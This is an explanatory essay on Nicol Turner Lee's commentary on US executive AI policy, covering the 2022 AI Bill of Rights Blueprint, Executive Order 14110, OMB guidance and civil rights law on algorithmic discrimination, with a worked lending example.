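# Nicol Turner Lee on US Executive AI Policy, from the AI Bill of Rights to Its Replacement

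## Nicol Turner Lee's work and the legal background to her commentary

Nicol Turner Lee is a sociologist who studies how technology policy affects marginalized groups. She is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and directs its Center for Technology Innovation. From 2022 onward, the White House published, revoked and replaced a series of policies on artificial intelligence (AI), and Turner Lee commented on them in articles, podcasts and testimony to Congress. She has mostly asked whether those policies would protect people from discrimination by automated systems, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about who gets a loan, a home or a job. Most of the White House documents bind only the government or no one at all, and the statutes that bind lenders, landlords and employers were passed decades before the technology existed.

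### Career and earlier research

Turner Lee came to AI from telecommunications. According to her Brookings staff profile, *Nicol Turner Lee*, she holds a doctorate from Northwestern University and was the first person to run the media and technology institute of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies. There she developed the first national study of broadband adoption among minorities, which the Federal Communications Commission later cited in its National Broadband Plan. Her book *Digitally Invisible: How the Internet Is Creating the New Underclass* (2024) continues that work on the digital divide. In 2023 she launched the AI Equity Lab at Brookings, which aims to make AI inclusive and non-discriminatory. ITIF, another Washington think tank, says the lab brings together experts from government, civil society, universities and industry.

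She has also advised the government whose policies she assesses. Her profile lists an AI safety board that the Department of Homeland Security convened and a National Academies panel on police use of facial recognition. The panel resulted from an executive order by President Biden.

Turner Lee wrote her main early statement on AI, *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation* (2019), with Paul Resnick and Genie Barton. They drew on two roundtables with 40 people from universities, companies and civil society, and defined bias as outcomes "systematically less favorable to individuals within a particular group" where no relevant difference between groups justifies the harm. Bias in this sense can be unintentional. One of their examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon built from ten years of résumés, mostly from men. It marked down any résumé containing the word "women's", and Amazon dropped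 the tool.

Much of the Brookings paper concerns proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a trait the system never receives. When Amazon chose neighborhoods for same-day delivery, it considered the number of Prime members in a zip code, the distance to a warehouse and the supply of couriers. Race was not one of the factors, but the selection excluded poor, predominantly Black neighborhoods. The three authors concluded that a system without access to a sensitive trait can produce the same outcome as one that uses the trait to discriminate.

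They also acknowledged that fairness is hard to measure. Their example is COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants were more likely to receive a high score than white defendants who were equally likely to reoffend. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that Black and white defendants with the same high score reoffended at almost the same rate. Both findings can be true of the same software, because in general no system can equalize every kind of error rate between groups at once. Somebody has to decide which errors matter most in a given setting, and Turner Lee and her co-authors held that this decision requires human judgment rather than mathematics.

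They wanted Congress to clarify how civil rights law applies to digital practices and to create legal safe harbors for companies that use sensitive data to test their own systems for bias. For self-regulation, they proposed a voluntary "bias impact statement", a list of questions for developers to answer before building a system: whom it will affect, whether the training data are diverse enough, how the developers will detect bias, and what threshold will trigger a correction.

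Brookings takes no institutional position on these issues, and its publications carry a notice that each represents only its author's views. In her testimony to a House subcommittee, *How the White House Executive Order on AI ensures an effective governance regime*, Turner Lee (2024) disclosed that Google, Meta and Microsoft are general, unrestricted donors to Brookings and stated that no donation influenced her findings. All three companies had signed the voluntary commitments she described in the same testimony, and employees of all three (Meta was then Facebook) spoke at the 2019 roundtables. These ties are a reason to check her claims about industry against other evidence, though they do not show that the donations influenced those claims.

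### What each kind of document can require

Turner Lee comments on documents that differ widely in legal force. The table also includes agency regulations, because the civil rights statutes work largely through them.

| Kind of document | Example | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House blueprint | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | Nobody | Any later administration, by withdrawing or ignoring it |
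| Voluntary commitments | Company pledges of 2023 | The signatories, in reputation more than in law | Each company, for itself |
| NIST framework | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Nobody; organizations choose whether to use it | NIST, by revising or withdrawing it |
| Executive order | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Federal agencies, within existing law | A later president; Congress; a court, if the order is unlawful |
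| OMB memorandum | M-24-10 (2024), M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), or the president |
| Agency regulation | Regulation B, on credit | Businesses that the underlying statute covers | The agency, by making a new rule; Congress; a court |
| Statute | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Everyone within its terms | Congress; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |

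The Blueprint sets out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. A bank does not break the law merely by ignoring them, and a rejected borrower cannot sue under them. An agency can base a binding rule on one of these principles, but the rule's legal force comes from the statute that gave the agency its powers.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the voluntary commitments in July 2023, and eight more companies joined them that September. Turner Lee summarized the commitments as covering security testing, protection of unreleased models, public reporting of what the systems can and cannot do, and ways to mark AI-generated content.

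The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, wrote its framework to give organizations a common method for finding and managing the risks of AI. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems, one of which is fairness "with harmful bias managed", and sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is not specific to any industry, so a hospital and a bank can both use it, but it does not set the approval rate at which lending becomes discrimination. NIST expects to finish a full review of the framework by 2028.

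Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes executive orders as directives from the president to officials of the executive branch. An order can place duties on private companies only where Congress has already given the president that power. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on securing supplies for national defense, to require reports from developers of the largest AI models. OMB, the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, turns a president's policy into instructions for agencies. Its memoranda affect private firms indirectly, when agencies write the requirements into contracts. A new president can undo these policies quickly. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office.

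A president cannot revoke a statute but can tell agencies to stop enforcing parts of it, as has happened with the civil rights law Turner Lee relies on.

### Civil rights law and the two kinds of discrimination

In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), Turner Lee told a House subcommittee that the United States depends largely on existing laws to protect consumers in digital spaces. She named the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the laws that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces.

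The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes on the basis of race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in every aspect of a credit transaction. According to LexBlog, its protected traits also include age, marital status and income from public assistance. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the central employment statute and covers hiring, promotion and firing. A lender or employer that uses software to make a decision remains responsible for that decision under these laws.

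Lawyers distinguish two ways of breaking anti-discrimination laws. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high school diploma and test scores for better jobs. This excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company had not shown that the requirements were related to the work. Intent does not matter in such a case, though an employer is not liable if business necessity justifies the policy, as Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes.

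Disparate impact is usually the legal theory that matters for algorithms, because a model has no intent and its designers may not have meant to discriminate. Its legal basis is stronger under some statutes than others. It is strongest in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In housing, it rests on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*, which NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* describes as confirming the government's earlier reading of the Fair Housing Act. In credit, it rested for decades on Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA. That regulation had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

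The Trump administration set out to end disparate-impact liability. In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, the president directed all agencies to give it low priority in enforcement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that the doctrine leads to policies meant to rebalance outcomes along racial lines, and so undermines equal treatment of individuals. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from its Regulation B. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

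None of this changed the text of ECOA, and it is up to the courts to decide whether the CFPB has read the statute correctly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the answer unclear in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers had sued over the rule on October 29, 2026. It was the second such suit. In September, fourteen state attorneys general had stated in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they would continue to enforce them, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

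### A lending example

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 2,000 applications for personal loans, half from racial group A and half from racial group B. Its model doesn't use race, but it does use zip codes, because past borrowers in the north of the city repaid more often than those in the south. The model approves 70 percent of northern applicants and 40 percent of southern ones. Within each area it approves both groups at the same rate, but the groups are distributed differently between the two areas.

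| | Northern applicants | Southern applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 200 | 560 + 80 = 640 | 64% |
| Group B | 300 | 700 | 210 + 280 = 490 | 49% |

The whole gap of 15 percentage points comes from the zip code, and leaving race out of the model did nothing to prevent it. Turner Lee made the general point in the 2023 Brookings podcast *Unpacking President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence* that a company can break the law even if it collects no sensitive information about groups.

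Suppose the lender turns down a woman from group B who lives in the south. To prove disparate treatment, she would need evidence that the lender chose zip codes because of race, such as an internal email, and here there is none. In a disparate-impact claim, she would usually first identify the zip code as the cause of the gap. The lender would then answer that zip codes predict repayment, which is a legitimate business reason. She could still win if another method would serve that purpose with less harm.

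Suppose the lender could replace the zip code with each applicant's record of paying rent. The new model makes the same 1,130 loans, but 600 go to group A and 530 to group B, so the gap shrinks to 7 points. Defaults rise from 45 to 47. Those figures would give her a strong case. If defaults instead doubled to 90, the lender would have a good defense, and the original gap might well be lawful, even though it was enough to raise the claim.

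She would need to know that a model made the decision, that it used zip codes, how often it approved each group, and whether a workable alternative existed, all of which is hard for her to find out. ECOA entitles her to the reasons for her own denial. As Turner Lee told Congress, the CFPB under Biden insisted that lenders must give accurate reasons even when their models are complex. But a letter that truthfully cites her zip code would contain nothing about the other 1,999 applicants. The lender may not know the group rates either. Upturn (2022), which was arguing for a new federal rule on discrimination, observed that civil rights laws do not require companies to take comprehensive steps to measure algorithmic discrimination. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask an applicant's race, which is one reason a safe harbor for testing could matter.

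A public enforcer that can demand records is much better placed than an individual applicant. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender over allegations that it failed to mitigate the risk that its automated underwriting would harm Black, Hispanic and noncitizen students. So the retreat of federal agencies probably harms applicants more than the change in legal theory alone would suggest. An applicant's options also depend on the type of loan. She could invoke the Fair Housing Act and the 2015 decision for a mortgage, but for a personal loan she would have to persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong about ECOA, or find a state law that helps her.

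### Dates of the main documents

- October 4, 2022: Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- January 26, 2023: NIST AI Risk Management Framework, version 1.0.
- July 21, 2023: voluntary commitments from seven AI companies.
- October 30, 2023: Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- November 2023: OMB's draft guidance on federal agencies' use of AI.
- March 2024: OMB memorandum M-24-10, the final version of that guidance.
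- January 20, 2025: President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110.
- January 23, 2025: Executive Order 14179, the start of the replacement policy.
- April 2025: OMB memorandum M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10.
- April 23, 2025: Executive Order 14281, against disparate-impact liability.
- July 2025: AI Action Plan.
- July 2025: executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government.
- April 22, 2026: CFPB rule removing the effects test from Regulation B.

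## The 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and has no power to make regulations, published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on October 4, 2022. Turner Lee supported the rights in the 73-page document but doubted that anyone could enforce them.

### The five principles

The Blueprint does not define AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on the text at OSTP, defended that choice in an interview, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Hendrix, 2022). He argued that an organization can call a simple statistical model AI when it wants to sell it and something else when it would rather not discuss it. OSTP therefore asked instead whether an automated system could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services.

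The table summarizes what OSTP wanted from whoever builds or runs such a system.

| Principle | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Consult the communities affected, test before launch, monitor afterward, and be ready to withdraw the system or never deploy it |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Use representative data, guard against proxies, make the system accessible to people with disabilities, and keep testing for disparities and reducing them |
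| Data privacy | Collect only the data strictly necessary, ask permission in plain language, and limit surveillance |
| Notice and explanation | Tell people that an automated system is in use, who is responsible for it, and how and why it produced their result |
| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | Let people opt out where appropriate, and give them prompt access to a person who can correct errors |

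OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination to include both unjustified different treatment and unjustified impacts, so the second principle covers disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. OSTP also wanted each system to be evaluated independently and the evaluation, including disparity test results, to be made public whenever possible. If the lender in the earlier example had followed the Blueprint, the rejected borrower could have looked up its approval rate for each group.

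### What Turner Lee welcomed

Turner Lee moderated a public discussion of the Blueprint on December 5, 2022. The panelists were Sorelle Friedler of OSTP; Harlan Yu, who directed Upturn, a group working on technology and civil rights; Alex Engler, a Brookings colleague; and Jerome Greco, who supervised the digital forensics unit at New York's Legal Aid Society. In Brookings' transcript, *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Turner Lee calls the Blueprint "long overdue" and a "glide path on what equity looks like". She mostly asked questions, but she also promoted her own idea of an "Energy Star rating" for AI. She thought consumers deserved a label that told them about an AI product's design and whether it would work well for them.

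After the event, Brookings published *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which appears to be by Turner Lee and Jack Malamud, whom Brookings lists as a former research and administrative assistant at her center. They credited some of their recommendations to the panelists, so not every idea in the article came from Turner Lee.

Turner Lee and Malamud described the five principles as crucial and the White House's influence as an encouraging first step. Engler had said at the event that this influence mattered because, although the Trump administration issued two executive orders on AI, no administration had set out the technology's risks to civil rights so broadly before.

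The article also credits federal agencies for early activity. At least five had adopted guidelines for their own use of automated systems, including the Department of Defense and the Agency for International Development. At least a dozen had issued "some sort of binding guidance" for the industries they oversee. The article's two examples are business guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Food and Drug Administration's principles for machine learning in medical devices. "Binding" is too strong for these, since both are advisory. They also predate the Blueprint.

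### Enforcement and self-regulation

The article's most basic criticism is that the Blueprint has no mandatory rules, no enforcement regime and no central body to oversee it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote in its disclaimer, *About this Document*, that the Blueprint is not U.S. government policy and that nobody has to comply with it.

Venkatasubramanian gave Hendrix a practical reason for this. OSTP cannot make law, and its staff had to have lawyers present even to talk to regulators. He thought the document might never have appeared if they had tried to make it binding. He preferred to publish it and let agencies, state legislatures and advocates use whatever parts they could, without waiting for Congress. Friedler's reason, given at the Brookings event, was that litigation starts after someone has been harmed. She wanted engineers to use the Blueprint as a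 checklist and build in protections before then.

Both reasons are sensible, but neither helps a person harmed by a company that ignores the checklist. Engler supported OSTP's general approach but told Hendrix that calling a large advisory document a bill of rights was probably a communications error. The US Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, warned that the Blueprint "could handcuff America's ability to compete", WRAL TechWire reported. The Chamber preferred voluntary frameworks like the one NIST was then developing. The Blueprint was also voluntary, so the Chamber was presumably worried about the rules that might follow from it.

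Turner Lee and Malamud also thought that OSTP expected too much of companies, which generally profit from the opacity of AI, including from what they infer about users who never supplied demographic information. Friedler had been more hopeful at the event. She said that testing and monitoring are already standard practice in software engineering, and that some companies' ethical principles had changed how they worked. She thought that respect for people's rights could become a competitive advantage.

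Friedler's argument is most convincing for tests that make a product work better. A company that tests for racial disparities may produce evidence against itself, so it has a reason not to test unless the law requires the test or protects companies that run it. Turner Lee doesn't reject self-regulation, though. Summing up the event, she said the task would need "some self-regulatory action with federal responsibility".

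### Agencies' capacity and civil rights law

Some agencies had done much more than others. The Brookings article attributes this partly to staffing and partly to each agency's progress on the previous administration's AI guidance. Engler said at the event that only a handful of people at the Department of Education worked on these issues. He also said that only the Department of Health and Human Services had properly answered a Trump order requiring agencies to report what authority they had over algorithms in their fields.

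More staff would solve only part of the problem, because agencies also have different legal powers. Engler told Hendrix that the FTC can demand data from companies, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can pursue an employer that uses a hiring tool but not the company that sells it.

Turner Lee's main contribution to the discussion was to ask whether civil rights law works online at all. She told Greco that the system was not designed to reduce risk in digital settings and that nobody had really challenged it on that point. People can't see how an algorithm has treated them or compare their treatment with anyone else's, and she was unsure whether the law was agile enough to let them take a complaint to court.

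Greco answered with an example from his criminal cases. Police run a photograph through facial recognition and get a possible match. They put that person's picture in a photo lineup with people who look similar, and a witness picks someone out. The software's match is not evidence at trial, so Greco gets no hearing on whether it was reliable. He can challenge the lineup, but he said he would need a new statute to challenge the search that put his client in it. His example supports what Turner Lee said about opacity, though the obstacle he described is in criminal procedure, not civil rights law.

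Yu had more confidence in existing law. He thought many agencies already had the authority they needed but had not applied it to new technology. He mentioned a federal settlement with Meta earlier that year, in a case the government had brought under the Fair Housing Act over software that showed housing advertisements to some people and not others. A settlement sets no precedent, but this one suggests that public enforcers can apply an old statute to an algorithm. So the weakness Turner Lee pointed to probably has more to do with detection and proof than with the wording of the statutes.

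### The treatment of law enforcement

Turner Lee and Malamud considered the "carving out of law enforcement" perhaps the Blueprint's greatest limitation. They argued that facial recognition and similar tools can lead to false arrests and disproportionately affect people of color. The exclusion extended even to federal bodies such as the Capitol police, airport security and border officers. Among the panelists at the event, Greco called the exemption the most disappointing part of the document, and Yu was "extremely troubled" by it. Turner Lee remarked that the subject needed its own panel. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, had objected to any such carve-out when the Blueprint appeared.

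The disclaimer by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is less sweeping than the word "exclusion" implies. OSTP wrote that the principles place no limits on what agencies may lawfully do, and it named policing, national security and intelligence work in particular. That statement covers every agency, and it has little legal effect because the document isn't binding. The disclaimer also makes two more specific allowances. Police may adjust or omit notice to protect their sources and methods. National security work, which OSTP takes to include some law enforcement and homeland security, is to have "alternative, compatible safeguards" under existing policies, such as the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI.

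The Blueprint nonetheless covers criminal justice. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) listed it as a sensitive domain, in which a human should consider any adverse or high-risk decision, and named unlawful surveillance and excessive punishment among the harms it had in mind. When Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer announced the Blueprint on OSTP's behalf, they said it was for, among others, "the fathers wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition technology".

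OSTP applied its principles to criminal justice and then told police agencies they could depart from them. Turner Lee and Malamud overstated the point, but a weaker form of their objection holds. Greco conceded that police would have been hard to persuade in any case, but he thought an explicit exemption emboldens agencies already used to escaping scrutiny. Yu thought political conditions were such that the document could not have come out without the disclaimer. Without it, a person whom police misidentified could have cited a stronger statement but would still have had no right to enforce.

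OMB's 2023 draft guidance listed police uses of AI among those it presumed to affect rights, as the Policing Project noted, but the guidance did not bind state or local police. In *States can—and should—regulate AI in criminal justice*, Bains, Chohlas-Wood and Kinsey (2026) pointed to wrongful arrests involving AI tools and argued that state legislatures should set rules.

### Remedies

Turner Lee and Malamud wanted rules written sector by sector, since health care, housing and education use automated systems in different ways. They contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, which covers many sectors in a single law. Engler and Yu had argued for the sectoral approach at the event. Yu's example was a tenant whom landlords keep rejecting because data brokers sell the record of an old eviction filing. If policymakers treat this as a housing problem, they can have courts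 seal eviction records at the time of filing, a solution they might never find if they debated algorithms instead. Engler admitted that "you get nothing" under this approach when an agency doesn't want to act.

Evans (2023), in *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, extends the case for sector-specific rules by arguing that general rules like the Blueprint's fail. In medicine, privacy rules that rely on each patient's consent can bias the data used to train a system and so worsen inequities in care. If Evans is right, the Blueprint's principles on privacy and discrimination can conflict, and someone who knows the sector has to decide between them.

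The article recommends that OSTP either add guidelines for law enforcement to the Blueprint or bring the relevant agencies under it. It also calls for a review of how police buy AI systems.

Turner Lee and Malamud proposed that the White House appoint a new commission on civil rights to evaluate how well existing laws fit the digital environment. The idea seems to have originated in their article, since nobody raised it at the event, and it follows from the question Turner Lee put to Greco. They were especially concerned about companies that infer a person's demographic traits without confirming them, because such inferences can produce a disparate impact. They did not specify the commission's members, powers or deadline, or explain why the work required a new commission when the United States has had a Commission on Civil Rights since 1957.

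They concluded that legislation "might be the only way to make these rights stick". They wanted Congress to pass data privacy rules and set clear guidance for auditing automated decisions in credit, housing, hiring, education and health care. Engler expected a long series of adjustments rather than one law that settled the matter. An audience member cited a precedent for quick action, a 1973 government report on computer records that led almost immediately to the Privacy Act of 1974. The transcript attributes an answer about pending bills to Turner Lee, but Government Technology's *The AI Bill of Rights Is 'Mile One of a Long Marathon'* credits it to Yu. Members of Congress have since reintroduced an AI Civil Rights Act, according to Fox News.

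### Whether federal departments followed the Blueprint

Yu predicted at the event that the Blueprint's reputation would depend on what agencies did with it. For *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024), Lage, Pruitt and Arnold began searching the public records of the 15 federal departments a year after the Blueprint's release. Five departments had mentioned the Blueprint by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of its principles.

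Much of that work had other origins. NIST, at Commerce, had started on its risk framework in July 2021. Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 to comply with a Trump executive order. Lage and colleagues judged the Blueprint's influence to be limited or nonexistent, and thought the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had probably done more to move departments to act.

The study could have missed some of the Blueprint's influence, because Lage and colleagues conducted no interviews and officials who follow an advisory paper have no reason to record that they did. It also did not systematically cover private companies or independent agencies such as the FTC and the EEOC. Even so, the results are what one would expect if Turner Lee was right about enforcement. They also weaken her article's more hopeful point, because agency activity that began before the Blueprint,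 or for other reasons, is not evidence that the Blueprint worked.

Departments did respond to executive orders. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, asked the White House to issue a new order requiring agencies to apply the Blueprint to their own use of AI. The center counted more than 63 civil rights organizations that favored making the Blueprint binding.

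## Executive Order 14110 and the guidance to federal agencies

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, turned parts of the nonbinding Blueprint into binding instructions for federal agencies. Turner Lee welcomed the order on television the same day and later defended it before a House subcommittee, but she doubted how much it could help people harmed by companies' systems.

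### Civil rights in the order

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers security, immigration, jobs, privacy and much else. Section 7 is about equity and civil rights. In it, Biden told officials to apply existing law to AI, and gave most of them deadlines. The section created no new ban on discrimination.

| Official or agency | Task in section 7 | Deadline | Duty or request |
|---|---|---|---|
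| Attorney General | Have the heads of federal civil rights offices meet to discuss using their powers against algorithmic discrimination | 90 days | Duty |
| Attorney General | Report on AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons, and recommend safeguards | 365 days | Duty |
| Health and Human Services | Publish a plan for states' use of automated systems in benefit programs, including checks for unjust denials and appeals to a person | 180 days | Duty |
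| Housing and Urban Development | Issue guidance on tenant screening and on digital advertising of housing and credit | 180 days | Duty |
| Labor | Issue guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring | 365 days | Duty |
| CFPB and Federal Housing Finance Agency | Consider requiring the companies they regulate to check underwriting models for bias | None | Request |

The last row applies to the lending example. Biden left independent regulatory agencies out of the order's definition of an agency and only "encouraged" the CFPB to act. If the CFPB had done so, the lender might have had to estimate how often its model approved applicants from each racial group. The borrower could not enforce the order in court, because its closing provisions state that it creates no enforceable right against the government or any other person.

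Biden's order covered law enforcement, which the Blueprint had largely left to its own rules, but mainly as a subject for study. The Attorney General's report was to recommend limits on police use of AI, but the order itself imposed none. A separate instruction to prevent discrimination in federal programs and benefits did not apply to agencies' civil or criminal enforcement powers.

### The reporting rule for large models

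Section 4.2 of the order placed duties on private companies. Citing the Defense Production Act, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

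Until the department set its own criteria, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would need about 12 days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

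Software that scores loan applications or screens tenants is normally far smaller than this. A company could therefore have to send the government regular reports on a chatbot that had harmed nobody, while a landlord whose screening tool disproportionately rejected Black applicants had no new duty under the order. Mark MacCarthy, a colleague of Turner Lee's, made a similar complaint in *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, a collection of short reactions by Brookings scholars. He thought that, outside national security, the order did little to compel companies to act in the public interest.

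### Turner Lee's first reactions

Turner Lee appeared on PBS NewsHour on the day of the signing, in a segment credited to Bennett, Cuevas and Jacobson. Asked about the tests for new models, she said the technologies already in use "are the ones that we're really concerned about". She was pleased that the United States had "gotten to the party", if late, but said the European Union had gone further, with prescriptive rules for high-risk uses such as credit and housing.

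Geoff Bennett, the presenter, then asked how the government would enforce standards for watermarking AI-generated content. Turner Lee answered that the order was "a nonbinding agreement", and later added that it was "not regulation". "Nonbinding" is wrong as a description of the whole order, because federal agencies had to carry it out and the Commerce Department had to impose the reporting rule on companies. But it fits the watermarking standards Bennett had asked about, which private companies were free to ignore, as MacCarthy noted.

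She was not entirely consistent on this point afterward. In January 2024, Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) correctly listed the requirement that some developers share safety test results in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*, but they also wrote that the administration's standards were enforceable "only on federal agencies". By March, she was telling Congress that the parts of the order based on the Defense Production Act were binding.

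Her contribution to the Brookings collection focuses on civil rights. She gave the White House "a round of applause" for advancing nondiscrimination and for urging agencies to reflect it in what they buy and use. She then asked how anyone would identify a civil rights violation in an opaque system, who would decide whether it deserved punishment, and what recourse the people it harmed would have. She expected Congress would have to give agencies guidance on these questions. She also wanted people who understand the affected communities to help design and deploy the systems.

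The order gives only partial answers. To identify violations, Biden told the budget office to make federal agencies assess their own systems for disparate impacts, but he only encouraged independent regulators to ask the same of private firms. Decisions about punishment stayed with the agencies and courts that already enforced each statute, and people who were harmed got no new recourse. Turner Lee also wrote that it was unclear how and when the Justice Department and other agencies would extend their authority to AI. Her criticism of the timing is slightly unfair, because the order set deadlines of 90 and 365 days, but those were for a meeting and a report rather than for enforcement.

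In the Brookings podcast of November 3, she noted that the order was mainly about federal agencies, which are not the ones "we often worry about the most". She liked its attention to fairness in criminal justice, which she contrasted with the Blueprint. But she wasn't sure the government could detect discrimination in opaque systems or had the capacity to act on it. She also doubted people knew when AI had made a decision about them, because nobody has to disclose it.

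She warned in the same interview that a new president would "diminish the power of this if Congress doesn't act". She and Malamud repeated the warning in January, writing that without legislation the order's guidelines might remain "toothless and transitory". President Trump revoked the order a year later, so it did prove transitory. "Toothless" is harder to defend, at least for the government's own use of AI, because the budget office was about to issue binding instructions on it.

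### The budget office's memorandum

Biden gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on how agencies should use AI. According to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), the office published a draft on November 1, 2023, and took comments until December 5. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), on March 28, 2024, the last of the 150 days (Young, 2024).

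The memo's stricter rules applied to AI that affects people's safety or rights. The ACLU quoted OMB's definition of a "rights-impacting" system as one with a "legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect" on civil rights or equal opportunities. OMB also listed 28 purposes, by the Center for American Progress's count, that it presumed to affect safety or rights, so that agencies would not have to argue about every case.

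For such systems, agencies had to follow minimum practices. Biden's order had told OMB to draw them from the Blueprint and the NIST framework, and suggested what they should include:

- consulting the public and checking the quality of the data
- assessing and reducing disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination
- telling people that AI is in use
- monitoring the system after launch
- giving people human review and a remedy when a decision goes against them

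The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which welcomed the final memo, also mentioned impact assessments and a right for the public to opt out.

If the borrower in the lending example had applied to a federal loan program that used the same zip-code model, the agency would probably have had to treat the model as rights-impacting. It would then have had to look for the 15-point gap in approval rates, try to reduce it, and give her a way to have a person reconsider her case. She could expect much less from a private lender. She could not have sued the agency under Biden's order for skipping these steps, though she might have had a claim under another law.

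An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a required practice for a particular system by finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, objected that agencies had "expansive discretion" in certain circumstances to waive the practices or opt out of them.

The ACLU approved of the memo's broad scope and improved transparency about waivers, but argued that the exceptions for national security and law enforcement seriously undercut it. The memo entirely or largely exempted national security systems and intelligence agencies. The ACLU feared that an exception for "sensitive law enforcement" information would weaken the protections further, and noted that the memo did not cover state agencies even when they received federal money.

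Turner Lee may well have shared some of the ACLU's objections, since she had criticized the Blueprint's treatment of law enforcement, but no comment by her on the final memo has been found. Her written testimony of March 2024, a week before the final memo's release, refers to the November draft. She and Malamud had described that draft in January, including its impact assessments and its requirement that each agency appoint a chief AI officer, and had called more substantial guidance for agencies "the right step".

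### The House hearing of March 2024

On March 21, 2024, a House subcommittee held a hearing chaired by Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican. The title on the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), made the majority's view clear. Turner Lee was the Democrats' witness. The other three witnesses came from organizations that favor light regulation: Adam Thierer from the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston from the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson from the Abundance Institute.

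All three argued that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act and bypassed Congress. Chilson (2024) set out the legal argument most fully in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Presidents typically use the act to give government contracts priority, and sometimes to pay for extra production capacity. Biden was using it to demand confidential documents, possibly from companies that had no contract with the government, rather than to increase AI production.

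Chilson also argued that the act grants emergency powers, and that no emergency existed, since the United States led the world in AI and its capabilities were growing quickly. The order's "ongoing" reporting duties had no end date. Finally, the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, which was considering AI bills at the time. In his view, the president could not preempt Congress by citing the act in general terms.

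Huddleston was more concerned that the order would make American companies seek permission to release new digital technology, after decades in which they had needed none. Her concern overstates section 4.2, which required companies to report on their models but not to get approval for them. Thierer objected to the civil rights provisions as well. He thought the order's open-ended language on algorithmic discrimination, together with its encouragement of the FTC, could lead to a new regulatory regime that Congress had never authorized.

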